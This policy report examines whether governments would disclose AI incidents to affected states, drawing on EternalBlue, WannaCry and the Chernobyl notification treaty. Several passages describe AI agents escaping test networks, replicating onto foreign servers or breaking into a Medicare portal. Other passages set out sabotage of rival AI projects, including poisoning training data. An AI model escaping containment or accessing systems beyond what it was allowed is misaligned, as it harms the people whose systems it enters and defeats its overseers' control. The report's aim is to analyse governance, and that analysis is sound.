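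The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an opponent is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether the maker can fix it. It weighs these defensive concerns against the flaw's usefulness for spying, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The government aims to tell the maker within seven working days of deciding to disclose a flaw, and the board must reconsider withheld flaws every year.

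The main virtue of the process is that agencies responsible for defence and commerce take part, so an intelligence agency can't decide alone. But it has produced, or at least failed to prevent, some harmful decisions to withhold software flaws. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years before attackers obtained EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it. The charter also allows agreements with foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses, and the public learns little about individual decisions.

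A board like this could decide what to do about AI incidents by asking much the same questions. It could ask how many countries run the vulnerable software, whether another developer's model is likely to gain the same ability soon, and whether the intelligence agencies want to keep the ability for themselves. The present process is not enough because it handles flaws in products, so it might cover the vulnerability an agent used to escape but not the fact that the agent escaped. It also normally discloses flaws to the product's maker, and an affected state may learn only that the maker has issued an update.

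China's rules let the government learn earlier of security flaws that others find. Under the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China must report a security flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

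A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in an American product could therefore tell its American maker, but could break the law by telling an Australian government agency that used the product. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the software's maintainers abroad.

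The Chinese rules would require an AI warning to reach the home government quickly if it involved a flaw in a network product, but would make it harder for anyone except the government to send that warning to an affected state. The American process leaves private researchers freer to warn foreigners about flaws they find themselves, but places no general duty on them to tell the government.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to tell

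A government may keep an incident secret to protect its lead over rivals. If the United States warned China that an American model could take over hospital software, Chinese developers would learn that the ability was achievable. The Trump administration has already tried to keep foreigners from using powerful models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected that defenders would lose good tools while America's adversaries advanced, according to the Associated Press.

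Intelligence agencies may want to keep an incident secret so they can use a dangerous ability it revealed against an opponent before anyone builds a defence. They may also have learned about a foreign AI incident by spying, and warning the affected state could reveal a source.

Embarrassment matters more when the government is partly to blame, for example because its own testers approved the system. Officials may also fear that an incident will strengthen the case for regulation they oppose. Industry's concerns about overregulation delayed the signing of the June order by about two weeks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the signed order gave the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier outline. An administration that had made that concession might not want the public to learn of an incident that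 supported the longer period.

Sabotage is a more serious worry. If a government admits that its leading laboratory briefly lost control of a powerful system, a rival learns that the system is powerful and that the laboratory's security is poor. The rival might then attack the laboratory's computers to steal the model or stop the project.

Governments also have selfish reasons to disclose an incident. An agent that has copied itself onto servers in six countries is hard to remove without those countries' help, and their logs may show what it did. A government that gives useful warnings can expect some in return. It may also prefer to announce bad news itself if it thinks others will find out, as happened when Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident.

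### A simple model of the choice

The following model is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative. Let C be the harm to a government from telling others about an incident, including embarrassment, a smaller lead over rivals and pressure to regulate. Let H be the value of the foreign help it gets by telling. The net harm from telling is C − H.

If the government hides the incident, it pays only if the facts come out, which happens with probability q. It then pays P, the cost of the facts becoming known, and K, the added penalty for having hidden them. The expected cost of hiding is q(P + K). Telling is cheaper when

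C − H < q(P + K), or equivalently q > (C − H) / (P + K).

Suppose C and P are both 100, because the same facts come out either way. Let H be 10 and K be 50. Telling means a loss of 90, while hiding means an expected loss of 150q, where q is the chance of exposure, so telling is better only if q exceeds 0.6. If the government puts q at 50 per cent, the expected loss from hiding is 75, so it keeps quiet. At 70 per cent, the expected loss is 105, so it tells.

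With no foreign help and no penalty for hiding, the break-even value of q would be 1, so a government with any chance of keeping the secret would keep it. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the result.

| Change | Telling pays if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Foreign help is worth 40 instead of 10 | 0.4 |
| The penalty for hiding is 200 instead of 50 | 0.3 |
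| Telling costs 40 instead of 100, because the warning is confidential | 0.2 |
| Telling costs 180 instead of 100, because it invites sabotage | No possible value |

Confidential warnings do well here because they avoid most of the embarrassment. This result depends on the recipient keeping the secret, so a confidential reporting system has to be good at preventing leaks. If the recipient leaks half the time, and a leak raises the harm from telling from 40 back to 100, the average harm is 70 and the break-even point rises to 0.4.

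The model's biggest omission is harm to other countries. If silence leaves Australian hospitals open to attack, their losses affect the calculation only to the extent that Australia's anger makes K larger. A government could follow the model perfectly and still make a choice that is much worse for the world than disclosing the incident.

The model also assumes that a government has a single time horizon. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year. The chance of exposure within ten years is then about 65 per cent, so by the first set of numbers the country should disclose the incident. But an official who expects to leave in two years has only a 19 per cent chance of still being in post when the facts come out, so by the same numbers, that official should stay silent. Most of the officials who make these decisions would leave their posts before the default ten-year classification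 period ended.

Real officials also don't know q, and they can delay the decision, an option the model leaves out. They may care about their reputation for honesty over many incidents, or they may expect other governments to conceal incidents too, so that the penalty for hiding one more could be small. Some will warn a victim simply because they think it is right.

Despite these gaps, the model helps explain why capability warnings are the hardest to obtain. There are no traces on a victim's computers, so q is low and depends mostly on people talking.

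### What governments would probably do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a great deal of secrecy around artificial general intelligence (AGI) in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier ability about three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects this gap to grow for AGI, because the project's leaders will fear public backlash, competitors who race harder and people who might shut them down.

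Kokotajlo expects those leaders to bring in the White House. If they didn't tell the President and an employee exposed the project, the President might shut it down. If he were already involved and believed that secrecy kept the technology from China, he would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. A few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. People outside the project would probably not learn of an AI incident within it.

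He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to stay hidden from the Soviet Union. If he is right that China's government will likewise find out about AI incidents through spying and hacking, secrecy would fail against the rival it is meant to keep uninformed. It would work much better against smaller countries that can't spy on American laboratories, so they would get no warning.

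This is a prediction about projects that may not exist yet, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in it. The record of disclosure in 2026 is mixed so far. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after working it out, but waited about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Companies have customers and courts to worry about, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what a government would do.

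Some forecasters predicted in 2025 that the US government would soon classify much of what AI companies know. Classifying a single incident report would be easier, since an official can mark a document secret in an afternoon and only a few people need to read it. The common objection that classification is slow and expensive applies more strongly to a sudden move to classify all of a company's research. Staff would need security clearances, which take months and which some would fail to get. The company would also have to change its buildings and computer systems and stop most work with foreign colleagues.

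Even people who want more warnings often assume that the warnings will be secret. In August 2026, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that protects civilian networks, called for a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly. The article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), proposes that the council examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, and write a classified assessment for one senior White House official.

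This design may help rival companies speak more openly, because they would meet in private. The agency's earlier scheme for sharing information about cyberattacks suggested that competitors would cooperate on those terms. But the article includes no step for telling an affected state. If the council met every week and worked well, the White House would know much more about dangerous AI systems, while other governments might know no more than they do now.

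*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations. Nine concern the American government's own preparations, such as auditors inside AI companies, a hotline staffed by AI specialists and regular emergency drills. The tenth is a way to communicate quickly across borders in an AI emergency. A government that adopted only the other nine would have more information to classify but no new way to share it with other countries.

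Legislatures may be unable to force a government to disclose an AI incident. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether six oversight bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Germany, France and Australia could each receive notice within 72 hours that their government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. It finds that at most one could lawfully do so today, because the statutes that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations.

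Malik and colleagues also write that no congressional committee was briefed before the deployment of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. They attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. The public learned of the operation years later through journalism. Governments have stronger reasons to hide a deliberate attack than an accident. Still, if a military AI agent escaped during a secret operation, the same rules could keep the legislators best placed to ask about the escape from learning of it.

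Some governments have disclosed AI incidents instead of classifying them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, published incidents from its own tests. But the institute's reputation depends on careful research, so it has more to gain from disclosure than an intelligence agency does, and its example is weak evidence of what the NSA would do. Australia's government also announced the Medicare break-in, but the government was the victim, and another country's company was to blame.

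None of these examples is a confirmed case of a state hiding a grave AI incident. A lack of confirmed cases would prove little, because the public does not learn of a successful cover-up. If governments had hidden three grave incidents in the past year, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of coming out within that year, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that all three were still secret.

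## What silence costs other countries, and what disclosure can cost

When a government hides an AI incident, other countries lose time they could have used to protect themselves. No known AI case shows this on a large scale yet. The closest documented parallel is EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA used the tool for more than five years while keeping the flaw secret. Former employees called the resulting intelligence "unreal," according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. They also knew the tool was dangerous. At first, a senior supervisor had to approve each target, and some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee said that a target who discovered the tool could have turned it against the entire US Department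 of Defense.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The Obama administration decided that the tools had lost much of their value for spying, and that the NSA should alert the makers of the affected software. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, according to its *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. The Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue, about a month later, as International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reports.

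On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. Computer owners had been able to install the fix for 59 days. For more than five years before the fix was released, the NSA could have prompted one.

The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) counted more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. The White House later put the total at more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). It also said the attack had cost billions, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). The victims included Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil. American systems mostly escaped, so most of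 the harm from a secret the United States had kept fell on other countries.

In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It locked 34 of them out of some devices and infected 595 general practices. Staff couldn't open patient records, and some hospitals lost the use of scanners and blood-testing equipment. Five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. That evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

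*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected trusts with uninfected ones. The infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day in the week of the attack, and the care they did not provide was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, but they call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, of which £72 million was for IT work after the attack. The department had little data on that work, so the £92 million figure is only a rough guess.

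The NSA's silence was only one cause of this damage. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, asked trusts to install the fix. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the advice. Before the attack, NHS Digital assessed security at 88 trusts, and none passed.

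Still, an earlier warning would probably have prevented much of the harm. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to update. Microsoft still supported Windows XP then, so it could also have fixed that older system, which some trusts were still using in 2017. Some attackers would have studied the fix and targeted organizations that were slow to update, but they would have had to build their own tool.

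The warning was also too quiet. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, said the NSA and Microsoft had handled the flaw properly in early 2017, but that no senior official had told the world how serious it was. Busy hospital staff may have taken the March fix for a routine Windows update. A government that quietly arranges a fix after an AI incident could also fail to tell others how serious the problem is.

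### Where the likeness to AI fails

Microsoft could protect customers who updated their software from EternalBlue by fixing one flaw. But if an AI model can find new flaws in hospital software, fixing the one it found in a test doesn't stop it from finding others. Hospitals would have to prepare for attacks without knowing their details, for example by keeping backups offline and separating their scanners from the internet.

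WannaCry also needed somebody to steal a tool and somebody else to use it. An AI agent can do harm without a thief or an attacker, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal. WannaCry had a kill switch that an outsider found within an afternoon, but nobody can count on an AI agent having one.

The NSA kept EternalBlue secret while using it as a weapon. A government that hides an AI accident often has no such tool to use, so its case for secrecy is weaker. But if a test reveals a hacking ability that its intelligence agencies want, its position is much closer to the NSA's. Even then, secrecy would probably give the agencies less time to use the ability than the NSA had with EternalBlue, because other developers are working towards the same abilities.

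### Accidents that look like attacks

An American company's AI agent might enter a Chinese power company's network while looking for data. Chinese analysts could trace the traffic to American servers and see what the agent did, but not why. An agent exploring a power grid looks much like a military hacker preparing to switch it off. If the US government knew that the intrusion was an accident and said nothing, Chinese leaders might retaliate.

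Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that agreed contacts and emergency procedures would help governments clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when they risk miscalculating. He was commenting on the planned US–China incident channel in The Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Governments can take a long time to establish who is behind an attack. Researchers noticed links between WannaCry and North Korean hackers almost immediately, but the British government did not publicly blame North Korea until October 2017, and the American government did not until December, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, defended the delay by arguing that a wrong accusation would have hurt national security more than a quick one would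 have helped it. In the meantime, Russian President Vladimir Putin had pointed to American intelligence agencies as the source, which was correct about the origin of the tool but did not identify who had used it.

An early notice would help analysts even if they did not fully trust it. Suppose they think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Home governments send a prompt notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and attackers send a fake one 20 per cent of the time. With these invented numbers, a notice lowers the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, and the absence of one raises it to 80 per cent. If governments never reported accidents and attackers never sent fake notices, silence would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

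One drawback is that once reporting is normal, a government that is silent because it doesn't know about an accident will look guilty. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not honestly have explained the attack in that time, but they could have said they were checking whether an American system was responsible.

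### Repeated errors and false beliefs

Secrecy can also lead developers in other countries to repeat an accident. A laboratory might discover that its agents can leave a sealed test network through the server that supplies software updates. It closes the gap, and its government classifies the report. A month later, a developer in Paris with the same setup tests a stronger model, and its agents escape by the same route. American companies share some safety information through an industry body, but that wouldn't help if the government had barred the first laboratory from discussing the accident.

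Reporting would not guarantee that developers learned from an accident. A ransomware attack in October 2016 led one English trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later. If an organisation can fail to learn enough from its own accident, some developers will surely ignore a notice about somebody else's. Notices are worth sending for the sake of the developers that would act on them.

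Governments that don't hear of incidents may also make bad policy. A health ministry deciding whether to let AI agents manage hospital records will probably look at how often such agents have misbehaved. If other governments have hidden four out of every five serious incidents, the ministry will greatly underestimate the risk. It can't correct for the missing cases, because it doesn't know how many there are.

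The same gap can make a rival's AI programme look more successful than it is. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Officials who saw the rival's successes but not its accidents would tend to overestimate its lead, and might then take that risk unnecessarily.

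### Countries that cannot check for themselves

A country with no specialists of its own may learn of a dangerous system only when a foreign government or company tells it, or when something breaks. At a UN summit in Barbados in late 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most of them must have no team.

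This dependence gives the home government power over the affected state. The home government could warn its allies first, or offer a warning in return for a vote or a trade concession. It could also play down an incident that its own company was responsible for.

Even a prompt and honest notice may not be enough for a ministry without a response team. England's health service had specialists, two alerts and a free fix, and WannaCry still disrupted a third of its trusts. The ministry would need plain instructions and probably a foreign expert to carry them out, but it can't ask for that help until it knows something is wrong.

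### What attackers can learn

Disclosure can also do harm. If governments reported AI incidents confidentially, they could prevent most public panic and keep technical details from most criminals. But confidentiality offers much less protection when the recipient is the rival that the government fears.

The most obvious danger is that a report will teach attackers how to cause the same harm. For many incidents, a government can avoid this by reporting what happened and how to protect against it, while withholding how the AI system did it. In the Medicare case, a warning to other countries with similar portals would have needed to name the vulnerable software, advise them to take it offline and describe the traces to look for in their logs, but it could have left out the commands the agent ran.

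The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a working tool for exploiting a Windows flaw, which even a novice could use. An attacker who knew only about the flaw would have needed time and skill to build such a tool.

The distinction protects people less well as AI improves. Skilled attackers can often work out a flaw from the fix, and an AI model may do this much faster than a person. If attackers have models as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, owners of vulnerable software may have only a few days to update before somebody builds a tool to exploit the flaw. Governments would have good reason to warn the most exposed operators privately before publishing anything, but not to leave them uninformed.

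Disclosure is hardest to defend when there is no good protection against the danger disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a cure takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They add that the software in power and water systems can go without updates for years or even decades. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a particular virus with no vaccine, even a one-line public notice could tell a terrorist what to try.

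Other governments could still act on a confidential warning, by asking companies that make DNA to order to screen for the relevant sequences or by starting work on a vaccine. But a leak could be disastrous, so the home government would have a strong case for naming the virus to only a few people abroad. It could recommend tighter screening to a wider group without explaining exactly why.

### Leads and rival programmes

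Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, called disclosing every software flaw "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, who ran the agency from 2005 to 2014, said that it told software companies about roughly 90 per cent of the flaws it discovered. But a single dangerous flaw can matter more than hundreds of minor ones, and EternalBlue exploited a flaw that the agency had kept secret.

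A warning about an AI incident could reveal a country's lead in AI, and confidentiality doesn't help when the report goes to the rival itself. If a model had taken over a type of industrial controller, the American government could describe the controller's software flaw to China without mentioning that an AI model found it. That approach would not work for an escaped agent, because a country can't hunt for the agent without knowing something about what it can do.

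How much a government protects by hiding an incident depends partly on whether the model is public. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers already learn a lot from public models, and a brief incident report would add little. They can't copy an unreleased model this way, so a report about one could reveal much more.

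News of a lead could also prompt a rival to spend more on its own programme and test less. But the rival may already be moving as fast as it can. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that an alert system would change little about the competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

Reporting a failure can help a competitor. If American officials explain how an agent escaped from a test network, Chinese developers can close the same gap and avoid an accident that would have delayed them by months. But that accident could also have harmed Americans, since an escaped agent might not stay in China. Sharing a report seems worthwhile when it concerns how to contain a system. A report on how the developers trained the system would be much harder to justify, and an affected state would rarely need one.

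### Panic

Officials sometimes argue that the public will panic if it hears about a dangerous AI system. People might withdraw their savings because they fear an attack on banks, or hospitals might switch off computers that were working safely.

The WannaCry attack offers some evidence about the second fear. It locked 34 trusts out of their devices, and another 46 reported disruption. Some of those 46 had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough that day, so some of the overreaction came from too little information. Premature shutdowns don't explain all 46 cases, because the National Audit Office also found disruption at trusts that shared systems with infected ones. Ghafur and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage may even have helped, because patients could see which hospitals to avoid.

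Panic is more likely when officials can't tell people what to do, so a government might reasonably delay a public announcement until it has practical advice to give. It has much less reason to delay a confidential message to a foreign cybersecurity agency, whose staff are used to bad news. The main remaining danger is a leak, because the public might then hear that something terrible had happened without hearing how to stay safe.

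### Sabotage of AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a world in which states prevent one another from gaining a monopoly on the most powerful AI. A country that builds a vastly more capable system may be able to dominate the others if it controls the system, and may endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable such a project whether or not they expect its owner to keep control.

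The proposed name for this standoff is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. A state could act against a rival's project in increasingly severe ways:

1. spy on its staff and their communications;
2. sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs badly;
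3. openly attack the cooling or power systems of its data centres by computer;
4. bomb the data centres;
5. threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In theory, neither side should attempt a reckless bid for dominance, because each knows that the other can sabotage its AI project. The best-known precedent for such sabotage is the Stuxnet worm, but there is no publicly confirmed case of one state sabotaging another's advanced AI project.

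An honest incident report could make sabotage more likely. Suppose the US government tells China that an American laboratory lost control of an AI system for six hours. Chinese officials would learn that the system is powerful and the laboratory's security is poor, and they may conclude that the next failure could reach China. Some might then regard an attack on the data centre as self-defence. Keeping the report confidential would not prevent this, because the potential attacker is the government that receives it.

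Secrecy may not offer much protection either. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies is easy and that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough. If they are right, Chinese intelligence might learn of the accident anyway but not learn that the laboratory had switched the system off. A report could then make China less alarmed. It would be more likely to increase the danger if China had known nothing about the accident.

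Here too, the government can report that a loss of control occurred, whether anyone abroad is at risk and what it has done to stop the system, while withholding the laboratory's location, the gap in its security and most of what the model can do. These omissions make the report less useful to a saboteur, but it still discloses the alarming fact that control failed.

To reduce that alarm, a government might let foreigners confirm its claims. Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections, so that states need not rely on spies to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project had kept to its declared limits. They admit this is speculative. Until such inspections exist, a rival must decide how much to believe the government that had the accident.

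Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without errors, which makes sabotage easier to hide. When a model misbehaves, its home government may not know whether the cause was an accident or a foreign attack. Reporting the failure to the country responsible may confirm that the sabotage worked, but staying silent may deprive an innocent rival of the chance to help or to deny involvement.

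The risk of sabotage is therefore a serious reason to limit what a government tells a rival, and sometimes to delay the warning until the system is safely off. A delay of a few hours may do other countries little harm if the system never left the laboratory. But if copies may already be running on Chinese servers, the United States would be withholding the warning from the only people who could switch them off.

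## Nuclear accidents and the duty to notify

A 1986 treaty requires most governments to warn others of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radioactivity across a border. Governments negotiated it in four months, after the Soviet Union said nothing for almost three days about the explosion at Chernobyl. The duty to warn is one of the few existing duties of the kind that an AI treaty might create.

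### The silence after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, but they did not tell foreign governments or most Soviet citizens.

The outside world found out because of a Swedish power plant. At 9 am on Monday 28 April, technicians at Forsmark, 60 miles north of Stockholm, noticed worrying signals on their computers, according to Greenwald's *Deadly Meltdown* (1986). They suspected their own reactors. About 600 workers left the plant, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*, and staff went inside the chimney to look for a leak. It took until about 3.30 pm to rule out Forsmark, according to WISE International's *Accident and immediate consequences*. By then Sweden's radiation authority thought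 the fallout had come from somewhere in the east.

Sweden demanded an explanation from Moscow, and Radio Moscow broadcast a short statement at 8 pm. It said an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, the victims were getting aid and the government had set up a commission. The statement, as quoted by UPI (1986), did not say when the accident had happened, what had escaped or where the wind was taking it. The White House said the Soviet Union had apparently not notified the United States through diplomatic channels.

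The accident killed 31 plant workers and firefighters by September, and a prompt announcement would not have saved them. The delay mattered more for children who drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the first days are the most dangerous. Parents could have stopped giving their children fresh milk if they had been warned. A UN scientific committee later linked some 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. It isn't clear how many of these cancers an immediate warning would have prevented.

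Other countries also lost time. On 29 April Poland began giving out a potassium iodide solution, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, and more than ten million children received it. The solution works best before exposure, and a warning on 26 April would have let Poland start before the cloud arrived. Western European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Much of that food would have been unsafe even if the Soviet government had reported the accident immediately, so its delay caused only part of the losses.

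Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, said that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. They may not have expected contamination abroad, but it is hard to believe that they did not understand the scale, since the government evacuated a whole town on the second day.

### From guidelines to a treaty

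Before the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union had helped write international guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, some governments wanted a binding agreement. Experts expected that to take a long time, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, issued voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period*, 2006). The guidelines were in place when Chernobyl exploded but made no visible difference.

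Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. A reporter asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, what the convention would have changed in April. Blix answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

### What the Convention requires

Under Article 1, an accident counts only if it meets all of these conditions, in the text published as Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986):

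1. it involves a listed type of facility or activity, run by the state or by anyone under its jurisdiction or control;
2. radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape;
3. the material has crossed or may cross an international border;
4. it could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state.

The list of facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies on spacecraft. The duty covers private companies' accidents as well as governments'.

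The last two conditions are much narrower. A fire at a French reactor would qualify if the smoke could endanger people in Germany, but a worse accident in Siberia would not if its fallout stayed inside Russia. The Convention gives no figure for how much radioactivity is significant, so the home government must decide in the first hours, when it still knows little and has strong reason to hope the accident is minor.

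When Italy signed, it argued that governments should report every accident, including those with purely domestic effects. The Netherlands proposed that governments voluntarily report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. This test would have been easier to apply, because a government always knows whether it has ordered an evacuation. The conference referred the Dutch proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

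Under Article 2, the home government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident does or may physically affect. It can notify those states directly or through the agency. Article 4 then requires the IAEA to inform all parties to the Convention, its own member states, any other state at risk and relevant international organisations, so a government can't comply by privately warning only its allies.

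The first notice needs only the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. Article 5 lists the details that must promptly follow, as far as the government has them:

- the time, place and nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident will probably develop;
- what has escaped, in what form and quantity, and how high it has risen;
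- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- the results of monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site;
- how the release will probably change over time.

Nearly all of this helps other countries protect people. A government doesn't have to hand over the reactor's design or identify the operator who made a mistake. It must send updates. It may mark the details as confidential, but the IAEA must still circulate the fact that an accident has happened. Article 6 also requires the government to answer affected states' questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

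Article 7 requires each government to name a contact point that is available at all hours. The Medicare case shows why this matters, since OpenAI's warning sat for a day and a half in an inbox that nobody was watching.

The Convention is weak on enforcement. Article 11 lets a party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if negotiations don't settle it within a year, but states can opt out. The Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so on signing, according to the declarations collected in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. No article lets the IAEA inspect a site where it suspects an accident, and none sets a penalty for failing to report one.

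### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The duty does not cover nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, governments "may" report accidents that fall outside Article 1, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so when a weapons accident seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The United Kingdom declared that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of military accidents with effects abroad. The People's Republic of China (1986) confirmed a similar promise in a note of 24 November.

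India called the exclusion disappointing, because fallout from a weapon is as dangerous as fallout from a power station. It signed anyway, citing the nuclear powers' "solemn assurance". The promises probably helped win over countries that wanted a wider treaty, but they left each nuclear power free to decide later whether to keep its word.

The compromise made agreement possible within months. A treaty that required the superpowers to report weapons accidents during the Cold War might have taken years, and they might never have joined. The convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the latest count in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. North Korea signed in 1986 but is not a party.

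### The IAEA, ECURIE and the event scale

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre works around the clock to receive these notifications, pass them on and answer requests for help. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's history, the centre also deals with events outside the Convention's strict scope, whatever their cause. It can therefore ask about a suspicious reading before any government has admitted an accident, but it can't compel an answer.

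The European Union has a parallel system called ECURIE (European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange), based on a Council decision of December 1987. A member state that decides on widespread measures to protect the public from a radiological emergency must immediately tell the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected what it is doing and why. The Commission then alerts the other member states. If Belgium told a whole district to stay indoors because of a leak, it would have to report this without waiting to learn whether the leak would reach Germany.

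This resembles the Dutch proposal that the Vienna conference set aside. ECURIE also applies when a member state takes such measures because it has detected dangerous radioactivity from elsewhere. The IAEA's Convention obliges only the state responsible for the accident to give notice, so a neighbour that detects a radioactive cloud first has no duty under it to warn anyone.

The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is, much as magnitude is used for earthquakes. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. A failure of safety equipment can be rated even if no radioactive material escapes, so the scale also covers near misses.

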